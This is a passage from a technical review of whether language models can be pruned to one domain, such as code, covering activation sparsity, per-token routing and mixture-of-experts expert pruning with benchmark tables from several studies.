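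The union is therefore too strict a standard for a mask, since a neuron that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that fires on every second token. It helps to also know how often each neuron is active. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) counts a neuron as used if its activation is nonzero anywhere in a 512-token text, and reports the share of tokens on which the used neurons are active. A rarely active neuron can still matter a great deal on the few tokens where it fires.

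### What measured unions look like

The clearest measurements come from OPT, an older family of open models whose ReLU activation sets inactive neurons to exactly zero. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) found that, on average, about half of the neurons in OPT-6.7B stayed unused over the first 150 tokens of a Wikipedia text. If each token had used a random 3% of neurons, only about 1% would have stayed unused. Tokens within one text therefore share many of their neurons, and the set of neurons used grows much more slowly than random selection would predict.

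It is less clear how many neurons stay inactive over many texts. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. If they really are dead, one can delete them for every domain without loss. But in *Polar Sparsity* (2025), Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of Wikipedia text through OPT models and found that nearly all the neurons in the early layers fired on at least one of them. The results may differ because the studies used different texts or different sizes of OPT. It seems unwise to delete a neuron just because it has not fired yet.

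Shrestha and colleagues studied sparsity in batches. A server usually processes many users' texts together, and a single multiplication covers the whole batch, so it must include every neuron that is active for any of the texts. In the 66-billion-parameter OPT, on average less than 1% of the neurons in the early layers were active per token, so these layers stayed fairly sparse at practical batch sizes. In deeper layers, the batch required more neurons. In versions of LLaMA-2-7B that other researchers had altered to have sparse activations, most of the sparsity disappeared quickly as batches grew.

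For the LLaMA models, Shrestha and colleagues gave up on skipping neurons and skipped attention heads instead. Each text in a batch has its own attention computation, so the server doesn't have to keep every head that any text in the batch needs. A domain mask faces the same problem as a server skipping neurons for an enormous batch, because it has to keep the neurons needed for every token that anyone in the domain will write.

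None of these unions covers a domain such as code. Dong, Chen and Chi (2024) come closest to testing a domain mask in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*. They noticed that within one text, largely the same neurons have the strongest activations across tokens, a pattern they call flocking. Between two texts, the lists of strongest neurons overlapped little in most layers unless the lists were long. Their method, GRIFFIN, therefore makes a new mask for every prompt. After the full model reads the prompt, GRIFFIN scales each token's activations to the same overall size and sums their squares over the prompt for each neuron. It then keeps the top half of the neurons in each layer to write the answer.

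They compared this with fixed masks on XSum, a set of news articles for the model to summarise. The scores are Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

| Neurons used to write the summary | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.15 | 26.86 |
| Half, chosen for each article | 24.75 | 25.86 |
| Half, chosen for each batch of 16 articles | 23.75 | 24.37 |
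| Half, one choice for the whole dataset | 23.28 | 22.48 |
| Half, one choice from a single example | 21.11 | 19.76 |

When the same neurons were kept for the whole dataset, Llama's score fell by 14% and Gemma's by 16%, compared with 9% and 4% when the neurons were chosen again for each article. So even on one task and one kind of text, the models do better with a mask that changes. The fixed mask still worked much better than choosing half the neurons by the size of their weights, without looking at any text, which gave scores of 9.71 for Llama and 1.49 for Gemma.

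The test favours the fixed mask because the full model processed every prompt and the mask was built from the same articles being summarised. A model with half its neurons permanently removed would probably do worse.

The set of neurons that stays active within a text doesn't depend only on its subject. When Dong and colleagues shuffled the words of a passage or used completely random tokens, the flocking persisted and was perhaps even more regular. Some of the neurons that stay active throughout a Python file may therefore stay active throughout any text. The set also drifts as a text goes on. GRIFFIN's predictions got worse as the answer grew longer relative to the prompt, so a long program would gradually need neurons that its opening lines did not use.

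These results suggest that a fixed domain mask in a dense model can hardly be smaller than the set of neurons that one token needs, which is roughly 27% of the neurons in Qwen3-14B if the loss may rise by 2.9%. This is not a strict limit, because the strongest activations are not always the most useful and further training can change what a model needs. But the neurons in use change somewhat between neighbouring tokens and much more between texts, so the mask has to be a good deal larger. Half of the neurons was too few to summarise news without a clear loss, and code seems to tolerate pruning less well than summaries.

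### A new mask for every token

A mask that changes with each token can be smaller than a fixed one, but it saves much computation only if the computer can identify which neurons to skip before computing their activations. Tigges and colleagues computed all the activations and then set the weak ones to zero, which is fine for an experiment but saves little work. Two of the three matrices in a gated layer are used to compute the activations, so skipping 92.2% of the multiplications in the third saves at most 31% of the layer's arithmetic.

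Methods designed for speed add a small router that uses the model's hidden state to predict which neurons will be active, but the router also takes time to run. In Shrestha and colleagues' tests on the 66-billion-parameter OPT, the router and the reduced feed-forward layer together sometimes took longer than the full layer when many neurons were active.

In *WIDE* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a router in each layer selects which groups of neurons and attention heads to run for each token. It works with groups because selecting single neurons would take more time than it saves. Tokens in a batch still use different groups, so for each group WIDE sorts the tokens to put those that need it next to each other, and the processor can skip the remaining blocks entirely. Hu and colleagues first trained only the routers, with a penalty that pushes the model towards skipping a chosen share of the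 groups, and then optionally fine-tuned the model lightly with LoRA.

With half of the groups skipped and this extra training, Qwen3-14B kept 97.6% of its performance on multiple-choice tests and 88.2% on tasks where it had to write an answer. Fixed masks show a similar gap between the two kinds of task. Permanently deleting half of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, chosen by their effect on perplexity, lowered its average on seven multiple-choice tests from 71.6% to 39.6%, and training raised it only to 47.3%. This cut is much coarser than WIDE's, so the result is weak evidence of how a fixed mask over neurons would compare. In separate speed tests, WIDE read prompts up to 1.68 times as fast as the full model and wrote up to 1.55 times as fast.

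Like SEAP, WIDE saves no memory, because the next token may need the groups that the current one skips. Its routers use a little extra memory.

Dhar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by keeping most of the feed-forward weights on disk. After the first layer processes a token, a predictor with 2.86% as many parameters as the model guesses which neurons will be active in all later layers. The computer then reads from disk only the weights of predicted neurons that were not active on the previous token. Most active neurons stay the same from one token to the next, so only 15–18% of the rows it needs are new.

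This let Mistral-7B, whose weights take up 13.5 gibibytes, run with 9.0 gibibytes of available memory on a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. It generated 1.7 tokens per second with that much memory and 3.7 with 13.2 gibibytes. The widely used program llama.cpp, which loads missing weights only when it needs them, generated 0.2 to 0.3 tokens per second in this memory range.

That is a large improvement, but generating 500 tokens of code at 1.7 tokens per second would still take about five minutes. Reading from the disk took 80–87% of the time. Quality also falls with less memory, because fewer layers stay intact. With 20 of their 32 layers complete, Mistral kept about 95% of its accuracy on a common-sense test and Llama 3 8B kept about 92%, but only two complete layers fit in 9.0 gibibytes.

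With 14.8 gibibytes available, the whole model fit in memory and llama.cpp generated 7.7 tokens per second, so the new system was only 1.1 times as fast as llama.cpp. Dhar and colleagues regard storing the weights at lower precision as the natural first step for a model that is too large. At 4 bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 4 gibibytes instead of 13.5, without removing any neurons.

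## The view that the division by domain appears in mixture-of-experts models

The experts that a token skips in a mixture-of-experts model still take up memory. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, but each token passes through only 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. If the router sends code to one group of experts and medicine to another, the software firm could record which experts its code uses and delete the others.

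Such a mask would save memory but little arithmetic, because each token would still pass through eight experts.

### How a router could sort tokens by subject

At each layer, the router multiplies the token's hidden state $h$ by a matrix $P$ with one row per expert, which gives every expert a score. It keeps the few highest scores and turns them into weights, usually so that they add up to 1. The layer then runs the chosen experts, multiplies each output by its weight $p_e$, and adds the total to the running state:

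$$g = P h, \qquad \tilde h = h + \sum_{e \in S} p_e\,E_e(h)$$

Here $g$ is the list of scores, $S$ is the set of chosen experts and $E_e(h)$ is the output of expert $e$.

In an invented example, a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is large for code and the second is large for medicine. The router picks two of three experts.

| Token | Hidden state | Score of A, row (2, 0) | Score of B, row (1, 1) | Score of C, row (0, 2) |
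|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python keyword | (1, 0.2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Drug name | (0.2, 1) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Bracket in a medical text | (0.9, 0.3) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The Python keyword goes to experts A and B, with weights of about 0.69 and 0.31, and the drug name goes to B and C. The model never sends code to C, so the software firm can delete C. A medical publisher can't delete A, because a bracket in a medical text has nearly the same hidden state as a bracket in code.

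Any sorting of tokens by subject develops during training, since the router receives no subject labels. Each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. An expert that happens to get more code becomes better at code, so the router learns to send it more.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace this sorting to the hidden states. The router scores the experts for each token by multiplying the token's hidden state $h$ by a matrix $P$. The scores of two tokens therefore differ by $P(h_1 - h_2)$, so if the hidden states are close, the scores must be close too. This held on web text in all five models they tested. But tokens with very different hidden states sometimes went to the same experts and sometimes to different ones. A router therefore separates two subjects only if the model represents them differently, and may not separate them even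 then.

Training can also weaken the sorting. Developers often add a penalty for uneven use of experts, because otherwise a few experts might receive most of the tokens. Wang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this penalty makes the router ignore whatever all the hidden states in a batch have in common. If every text in a small batch is about medicine, the common part may be the subject. This could explain why models that balance expert use over small batches have developed no visible specialisation.

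### Syntax or subject

The best-known finding against the view concerns Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model from the French company Mistral with eight experts per layer. Its developers reported that the choice of experts depended mainly on syntax and hardly on subject. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025; not the team behind GRIFFIN) expected a different result in newer models, because each of 256 small experts per layer can be much more specialised than one of eight. Wang and colleagues suggest another reason for Mixtral's result: Mistral probably built the model by copying the feed-forward layers of an ordinary trained model into the experts, so the experts would have started out identical.

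An early open project called OpenMoE reported that routing depended on the token and not on its context. Wang and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by putting the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about programming. The router picked mostly the same experts both times in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They saw the same pattern with a six-token phrase in everyday and medical contexts. They think OpenMoE's routing didn't depend on context because the model had not been trained for long enough.

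*Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used English text alone to choose which experts of gpt-oss-20b to keep, and the pruned model still performed well in seven languages with varied grammars and scripts. That would be surprising if experts were divided by the surface form of the text, although it could also mean that the remaining experts were general ones.

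Wang and colleagues do find a division between whole datasets. When they compared 100 passages of general web text with 100 passages of mathematical web text, pairs from different datasets had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same dataset, and so tended to use different experts. Within mathematics, the pattern is harder to interpret. They ran solutions written by 60 models to 30 math contest problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to two different problems by the same model. The way a solution is written seems to affect routing as much as the problem does. This makes individual experts harder to explain, but it is less of a problem for the software firm, which needs a single set of experts for all its code.

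In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used the same experts to read a hard exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The experts differed only once the model started to write its answer to the question. Wang and colleagues then kept 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, using a single paragraph of text to choose them. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but far more on answers. A calibration set of prompts alone would therefore make some experts look dispensable even though the model needs them to write answers.

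### Experts that only one domain uses

To find specialised experts in DeepSeek-R1, Dong and colleagues added up each expert's routing weights over problems from mathematics, science and programming, and ranked the experts in each layer by the total. The top 16 experts differed largely between the three domains. The top 128 overlapped more, but many still belonged to only one domain. The top 128 found with only five programming problems overlapped with those from larger samples by more than 90%, and with 25 problems the overlap was 99%.

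They then deleted the experts that were in the top 128 for one domain and for neither of the other two. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved afterwards. The mathematics test is AIME 2024, the science test is GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice questions), and the code test is LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

| Experts deleted | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
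| None | 77.08 | 70.91 | 63.32 |
| Those specific to mathematics | 67.33 | 69.19 | 65.27 |
| Those specific to code | 78.67 | 71.72 | 55.68 |
| Those specific to science | 79.33 | 59.09 | 61.07 |

In every row, the largest loss is in the domain whose experts were removed, while the other two scores change by at most 2.3 points. This separation is cleaner than the one Siam and colleagues found among the neurons of ordinary models, because here mathematics and code are separated from each other and not just from dialogue. However, AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the drop in mathematics amounts to about three problems. The science result is also biased in the method's favor, because the test questions are a subset of the collection that Dong and colleagues used to rank the science experts.

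Removing a domain's experts also reduces performance only modestly. Without its mathematics experts, DeepSeek-R1 still solved 87% as many mathematics problems as before, so most of what it needs for mathematics must be in experts that other domains also use, or in the attention blocks.

### How many experts a domain can do without

To prune a model for one domain, Dong and colleagues use a method called EASY-EP. They sample 25 problems from the domain, let the full model answer them, and score each expert on the problems and answers together:

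$$I_e = \sum_t p_e(t)\,\lVert E_e(h_t)\rVert\,\big(1-\cos(h_t,\tilde h_t)\big)$$

The first two factors are the routing weight and the length of the expert's output, so an expert scores low if the router gives it a small weight or its output is small. The third factor is larger for tokens whose hidden state changes direction more when the experts' output is added.

Suppose one token's state barely changes, with a cosine of 0.9, and another's changes a lot, with a cosine of 0.5. Expert A contributes 2.0 to the first token and 0.6 to the second, while Expert B contributes 2.4 to the first and nothing to the second. Their total contributions are close, at 2.6 and 2.4. When each contribution is multiplied by the third factor, one minus the cosine, A scores 0.50 and B only 0.24, because B contributed only to the token whose state barely changed.

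Both refinements of the plain routing weight improved accuracy. When Dong and colleagues used the full score to prune DeepSeek-R1 to 64 experts per layer, the model solved 72.81% of the AIME 2024 problems. It solved 65.33% when the score omitted the third factor, 70.00% when it omitted the output length, and 2.67% when it omitted both.

They tested the pruned models on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, code, science, medicine, finance and operating a computer. In the table, "one set per domain" means a separately pruned model for each domain, and "one set for all" means a single model for all domains.

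| Experts kept per layer | How they were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | Full model | 67.20 |
| 128 | EASY-EP, one set per domain | 66.55 |
| 128 | EASY-EP, one set for all | 61.47 |
| 128 | Total routing weight, one set per domain | 56.49 |
| 128 | How often the router picks them, one set per domain | 31.59 |
| 128 | At random | 17.44 |
| 64 | EASY-EP, one set per domain | 45.22 |
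| 64 | At random | 3.26 |

Removing half of the experts lowered scores by less than one point on average. No ordinary model in the earlier sections did nearly as well after losing half of its neurons. The pruned DeepSeek-R1 also fits on one eight-GPU server instead of two, which made it 2.99 times as fast for the same amount of hardware.

But most of the experts that one domain can do without are apparently ones that the other tested domains can do without too. If the deleted half had served the other domains, a single pruned model for all six would have done far worse than the separate ones, and it did only about 5 points worse. Half of that gap came from one finance benchmark, on which the single model scored 57.95 and the finance model 78.80. With DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model of the same size that answers without long reasoning, the single pruned model did slightly better than the separate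 ones (54.92 against 54.12), and both did better than the full model (54.08).

Keeping only 64 experts, a quarter of the total, may be enough for one domain but far too few for another. The science score on GPQA fell only from 70.91% to 67.47% and the mathematics score on AIME 2024 from 77.08% to 72.81%, while the score on medical licensing questions fell from 92.66% to 26.63%.

### How much two domains' experts overlap

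Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PreMoE*, measured the overlap directly in DeepSeek-R1. They scored each expert using only the router's outputs. The score counts an expert on a token only if its share of the weight is at least as large as the top expert's average share in that layer. This discounts experts that the router picks often but rarely gives much weight. One expert was among the chosen eight on 48,168 tokens but ranked first on only three of them. Another was chosen on 8,382 tokens and ranked first on 4,979. When half of the experts are pruned, ranking them by how often the router picks them keeps the first expert and removes the second, while Pei and colleagues' score does the opposite. A code model pruned by counting the router's picks solved 5.88% of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 66.36% for one pruned by Pei and colleagues' score and 69.12% for the full model.

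The table shows the share of top-ranked experts that each pair of domains has in common, among mathematics, science and code. The last column shows the share that two random lists of the same length would have in common.

| Experts compared per layer | Shared between two domains | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 128 | 80–86% | 50% |
| Top 16 | 28–42% | 6% |
| Top 2 | 4–16% | 1% |

The few highest-ranked experts are mostly specific to one domain, while the many moderately useful ones are mostly common to all three. Zhou and colleagues' top 1% of neurons were also mostly specific. The first row matters most for pruning. Of the 128 experts that a code mask keeps in a layer, only 18 to 26 (7% to 10% of the layer's experts) would be missing from a mathematics mask.

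Those few experts can make a great difference. Pei and colleagues' science model had as many experts as their code model, but solved only 8.46% of the LiveCodeBench problems. The equivalent science model from EASY-EP solved 53.59%, so the damage also depends heavily on the score and the calibration set.

Pei and colleagues also compared specialists, each pruned for one domain, with a generalist that kept a single set of experts for mathematics, science, code and dialogue. Each average below covers three tests, one each in mathematics, science and code.

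| Experts kept per layer | Specialists | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (full model) | 79.65 | 79.65 |
| 128 | 78.73 | 77.69 |
| 96 | 73.89 | 71.07 |
| 64 | 62.83 | 49.46 |

With half of the experts left, the specialist scored about one point higher than the generalist. With a quarter left, it scored 13 points higher, and on code alone it scored 49.63 to the generalist's 20.22. If a model has many spare experts, pruning can remove the redundant ones first, whatever the model's purpose. The choice of domain starts to matter when only useful experts remain, and by then the specialist has also lost a good deal of performance.

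The amount of spare capacity varies between models. Pei and colleagues could remove only 31.25% of the experts in openPangu-Ultra, a 718-billion-parameter model from Huawei, before its average score fell by more than a point. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, their specialist models scored 79.92 with half the experts removed, compared with 80.69 for the full model, while EASY-EP's scored 54.26. The method of ranking experts mattered less in the larger models.

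### Specialised neurons inside shared experts

Zhou and colleagues try to settle the argument about syntax and subject by looking inside the experts. Their score is the contribution score from dense models, except that each activation is first multiplied by the routing weight of the neuron's expert:

$$I_j^e = \Big(\sum_t \big[p_e(t)\,h_j^e(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}\lVert v_j^e\rVert$$

Here $h_j^e$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in expert $e$ and $v_j^e$ is its output vector. Tokens that the router does not send to expert $e$ add nothing to the neuron's score.

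They applied the score to six models and nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of written answers and one of multiple-choice questions, while code had only written answers. They split each group's 128 documents into halves to test whether the score selected the same neurons on both. Among the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, two halves of one group shared 58% to 74%, depending on the model, and two different groups shared 15% to 24%. Random lists would share about 6%.

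Part of the agreement within a group could come from the router alone. If both halves send most of their tokens to the same few experts, their top neurons will be in those experts, and some will match by accident. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap that would result if each expert contributed as many neurons as it really did, but drawn at random:

$$O = \frac{1}{k}\sum_e \frac{c_e\,c'_e}{N}$$

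The list has $k$ neurons, each expert has $N$, and $c_e$ and $c'_e$ are the numbers of neurons that the two halves select in expert $e$. If an expert has 1,000 neurons and each half selects 100 of them, about 10 would match by chance. The overlap was higher than expected by chance in every layer and every group, by 22 to 40 percentage points on average, so the two halves agreed on particular neurons within an expert as well as on the expert.

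Experts are partly specialised by domain. Only 28% to 40% of a group's top neurons were exclusive to that group. Between 13% and 23% of the experts held more than their share of a given group's exclusive neurons, and the router sent those experts a larger share of that group's tokens than of other text, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. An expert can therefore receive a larger share of medical text and still process a lot of text from other subjects, which would explain why some researchers see a division by domain in the routing and others don't. Words and symbols common to all domains explain part of the sharing, as the syntax account predicts, but the separation between groups largely persisted on those tokens.

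The format of the task mattered almost as much as the subject. Averaged over several list lengths, two halves of the same group shared 61% of their top neurons for written answers and 67% for multiple choice. Written answers and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only 35%, and two different groups shared about 17%. A model that writes explanations for doctors may need noticeably different neurons from one that scores well on medical exams.

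Zhou and colleagues also used the score for pruning, by keeping the highest-scoring neurons across all experts in a layer. They made one mask for all eleven domains, so their results measure how much a mixture-of-experts model can be pruned without specialising it. When they kept 75% of the experts' neurons, the six models retained 91% to 98% of their original performance. When they kept 50%, the models retained 61% to 88%, and memory use fell by 36% to 43%.

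At the lower level, coding scores depended heavily on the calibration text. The pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 4.0% of the problems in a test of short Python programs when the calibration set covered all eleven groups, and 66.8% when it covered only the five groups with written answers. On another Python test, the same change raised the score from 0.6% to 63.4%. The model had the neurons needed for writing code, but the broad calibration set had ranked them too low.

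### Removing whole experts for code

The method REAP comes from the chip company Cerebras and the University of Calgary, where Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, set out to shrink models without further training. Its score is an expert's average contribution on the tokens that the router sends to it:

$$R_e = \frac{1}{|T_e|}\sum_{t\in T_e} p_e(t)\,\lVert E_e(h_t)\rVert$$

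where $T_e$ is the set of those tokens. EASY-EP adds up contributions over all tokens, so frequent use raises an expert's score. REAP's average protects an expert that the router seldom picks but that adds a lot when it does. When a token would have gone to a deleted expert, the router picks the next-highest one, and the damage depends on how large the lost contribution was and how different the substitute is.

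Lasby and colleagues found that merging similar experts, an alternative to pruning them, worked much worse for code. With half as many experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B had an average code score of 54.1% when pruned with REAP and 36% to 40% under two merging methods, compared with 55.8% for the full model. A merged expert applies the same blend of the original experts to every token, so the router can no longer choose between them. Merging would work well if many experts were near-copies of each other.

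For these tests, Lasby and colleagues calibrated on programming instructions. For the two largest models, they added examples of tool use and of software agents at work. The table shows scores with all experts, then with 25% and 50% of them removed. The code column gives the average score on two sets of programming tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25%.

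| Model | Parameters | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31 billion | 55.8 → 55.1 → 54.1 | 77.9 → 67.3 → 49.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 107 billion | 58.0 → 58.5 → 51.5 | 78.9 → 70.1 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 480 billion | 63.6 → 62.4 → 61.9 | 85.0 → 83.6 → 69.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1,026 billion | 63.1 → 64.0 → 62.4 | 87.2 → 80.9 → 63.6 |

Three of the four models kept at least 97% of their code score after losing half of their experts. The two largest also kept their ability to fix real bugs in software projects. On SWE-Bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-480B went from 54.0% to 52.2% and Kimi-K2 from 55.4% to 57.6%. The software firm could use these models, unlike any of the neuron-pruned code models that had no further training.

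A newer method, *OMP-MoE* (2026), does even better on Qwen3-30B-A3B. When pruning was calibrated on code, the model solved 93.9% of a set of short Python problems with a quarter of its experts removed and 89.6% with half removed, compared with 93.3% before pruning. When pruning was calibrated on mathematics, the model's score on school mathematics did not fall at either pruning level.

Storing weights at lower precision is still a better first step than pruning for saving memory. Lasby and colleagues stored the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B at 4 bits instead of 16, which cut the model to a quarter of its size and lowered its score on a code benchmark only from 81.4% to 80.5%. Deleting half of the experts instead halved the model's size and lowered the score to 78.0%. The two methods combine well. With 4-bit weights and half of the experts, the model was an eighth of its original size and scored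 77.6%, while 2-bit weights with all of the experts gave the same size but a score of 28.6%.

### What a code model forgets

With half of its experts removed, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 97% of its code score but less than half of its margin over guessing on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The code calibration may have deleted the experts that held the model's knowledge, but these scores alone don't establish that.

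*AIMER* (2026) includes a control that suggests otherwise for one model. It used REAP to remove half of the experts from ERNIE-4.5-21B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Baidu, calibrating once on code and once on general web text. The average on eight multiple-choice tests was 57.7% with code and 59.2% with general text, compared with 72.1% for the full model on the same tests in Lasby and colleagues' results. About nine-tenths of the loss after calibration on code would therefore have occurred without any focus on code, because the model had half as many experts.

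The result was different for DeepSeek-R1. Pei and colleagues tested their pruned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. All three pruned models below had 128 experts per layer. The broader generalist's calibration set covered other domains as well as mathematics, science, code and dialogue.

| Subject | Full model | Code specialist | Generalist | Broader generalist |
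|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.4 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| Computer science | 83.1 | 74.7 | 80.3 | 83.1 |
| Business | 81.3 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| Health | 75.5 | 34.7 | 59.9 | 69.4 |
| Law | 67.2 | 27.7 | 35.4 | 66.7 |
| History | 72.9 | 27.1 | 42.4 | 52.5 |
| All 14 subjects | 82.3 | 56.7 | 71.4 | 77.6 |

The code specialist lost more than half of its correct answers in health, law and history but hardly any in mathematics and business. The history scores are rough because they are based on only 59 questions, but the losses in law and health are just as steep.

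The law row is the best evidence in this section for domain-specific experts. Two models with the same number of experts scored 35.4% and 66.7%, and the only difference was the text that Pei and colleagues used to choose which experts to keep. The knowledge of law must be in experts that rank low for mathematics, science, code and dialogue, since dropping them does little harm to those domains and keeping them restores nearly all of the law score. ERNIE has only 64 experts per layer and may have too little spare capacity for such a clear division, or general web text may be a poor guide to which experts exam questions need.

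## Whether pruning on domain data beats pruning on general text

Two of Pei and colleagues' pruned models differed only in their calibration text, and one answered almost twice as many law questions as the other. The same swap can test the claim about narrow domains in any model. Take one model, one pruning method and one pruning ratio, prune once with text from the domain and once with general text, and compare the two results on a task from the domain:

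$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{domain text}} - A_{\text{general text}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy on the domain task after pruning with each kind of text. If the removed parts were spare capacity that no task needs, pruning with either text would remove much the same parts and the gap would be close to zero. A wide gap means the domain depends on parts that look unimportant on general text. The domain-pruned model's accuracy alone can't separate these cases, because a model that has lost only spare parts also does well.

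### The swap on school mathematics

Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of data on a small instruction-tuned Llama 3 model in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*. They scored every attention head and feed-forward neuron with a first-order gradient method and removed the lowest-ranked 10% to 50%. They computed the scores on 32 school word problems, 32 passages from a large collection of books, or both. The table shows the percentage of new word problems each pruned model solved and its average score on two sets of multiple-choice exams (MMLU and a set of school science questions).

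| Heads and neurons removed | Mathematics, pruned on word problems | Mathematics, pruned on books | Mathematics, pruned on both | Exams, pruned on word problems | Exams, pruned on books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| 10% | 70.8 | 18.7 | 67.5 | 51.1 | 50.5 |
| 20% | 63.0 | 7.7 | 55.6 | 45.3 | 43.1 |
| 30% | 50.6 | 4.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 36.8 |
| 40% | 36.9 | 2.0 | 27.0 | 34.3 | 32.2 |
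| 50% | 19.6 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 29.5 | 28.3 |

With 10% removed, the model pruned on word problems lost 1.5 points in mathematics and the one pruned on books lost 53.6, so pruning on word problems avoided 97% of the loss. With 50% removed, the gap between the two falls from 52.1 points to 18.1, about a quarter of what the model pruned on books lost at that level, because pruning then removes parts that mathematics needs, whichever text is used to select them.

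The gap is quite specific to mathematics. The two models' exam scores stayed within about three points of each other at every level, as did their scores on a test of following instructions, which also requires written answers (70.9 and 70.2 with 10% removed). Pruning with the books therefore removed parts that mathematics needs and the other tasks mostly don't, which is good evidence that such parts exist.

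It is much weaker evidence that these parts are enough. The mask made from word problems kept them, but the model still lost half of its mathematics score when 40% of its heads and neurons were removed. Its exam scores also fell no faster than those of the model pruned on books, so pruning on word problems didn't preserve mathematics by removing parts that the exams need.

Two features of the experiment probably widen the gap. The word problems used for pruning and testing came from the same collection, so the mask may fit that kind of problem better than it fits mathematics in general. Books also contain little arithmetic, which makes them a weak baseline. Some of the difference also comes from degenerate answers, such as repetitive ones. With half the parts removed, 51% of the answers from the model pruned on books were degenerate, compared with 10% from the model pruned on word problems.

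### Swaps that remove single weights

The first well-known attempt at domain pruning mixed the two kinds of text from the start. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor*, argued that a medical model needs general language ability as well as medical knowledge. Their method, D-Pruner, first uses general web text to estimate how much error the removal of each weight $W_m$ would cause:

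$$G_m = \frac{W_m^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{mm}}$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. It then runs 1,000 medical or legal examples through the model and computes gradients of a modified loss:

$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \lambda \sum_m G_m\,(W'_m - W_m)^2$$

$L_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary loss on the domain examples, $W'_m$ is the value that a training step would give the weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term, which penalises changes to weights that matter for general text. D-Pruner never takes the training step and uses the gradients only to score the weights, then deletes the lower-scoring half in each layer.

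Without the penalty, the mask is made from domain text alone, and the pruned model did slightly worse. In LLaMA2-7B, perplexity rose from 6.96 to 7.23 on a medical textbook and from 2.72 to 2.82 on legal text (the unpruned model had 5.49 and 2.26). These differences are small compared with the effect of the calibration set's size. Medical perplexity was 8.18 with 100 examples, 6.96 with 1,000 and 7.96 with 1,500.

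Zhang, Liu and colleagues also called the masks for different domains quite different, because in some matrices both masks kept only 35% of positions. But each mask keeps half of the weights, so two identical masks would share 50% of positions and two random ones 25%. Even in the matrices with the least overlap, 70% of the weights kept for one domain were also kept for the other. The masks overlapped more in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices.

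Tian and colleagues come closer to changing only the pruning data. They pruned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with Wanda, once with 128 passages of web text and once with 128 exam questions added to those passages. The questions came from the training sets of the three exams used for testing. With half of the weights removed, the average exam score was 67.3% with web text alone and 68.4% with the questions added, compared with 72.5% before pruning. Adding the questions recovered about a fifth of the loss. The score rose by 1.1 points on the medical exam and fell slightly on the general-knowledge exam. With 75% of the weights removed, the average was 34.0% with web text alone and 35.4% with the questions added. With 90% removed, both models scored at about chance level.

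The most carefully repeated comparison found no gap between calibrating on domain text and on general text. In *EfficientXpert*, Zhao, Pitts and Qin (2025) trained the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 on medical tasks, then removed 30% of its weights, using either a medical textbook or general web text for calibration. Over 30 random draws of the text, the scores from the two sources overlapped, both for their own method and for Wanda. The model was small and the pruning mild, and the weights had already adapted to medicine before calibration, so the calibration text had little left to add. They use general text for calibration and let the domain influence the mask through the trained weights instead.

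For the software firm, the more useful question is how narrow a domain should be. *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning* (Puccioni, 2025) used Wanda with calibration sets from three domains, and then with separate sets for Python, Java, C++ and JavaScript. Puccioni considers the accuracy of the four language-specific models acceptable compared with the full models, and concludes that tasks from different domains activate distinct regions of the network.

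The firm's Python model may also be able to write Java even if the masks for the two languages differ in many weights, as the overlap between D-Pruner's masks suggests. To find out, the firm has to test each of its four models on all four languages and see how far the scores drop on languages a model wasn't pruned for. Pochinkov and Schoots had trouble removing Python without harming other programming languages, so the drop may well be small. In that case, a single mask calibrated on all the languages the firm uses would do nearly as well as four separate ones.

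### Why the gaps differ so much

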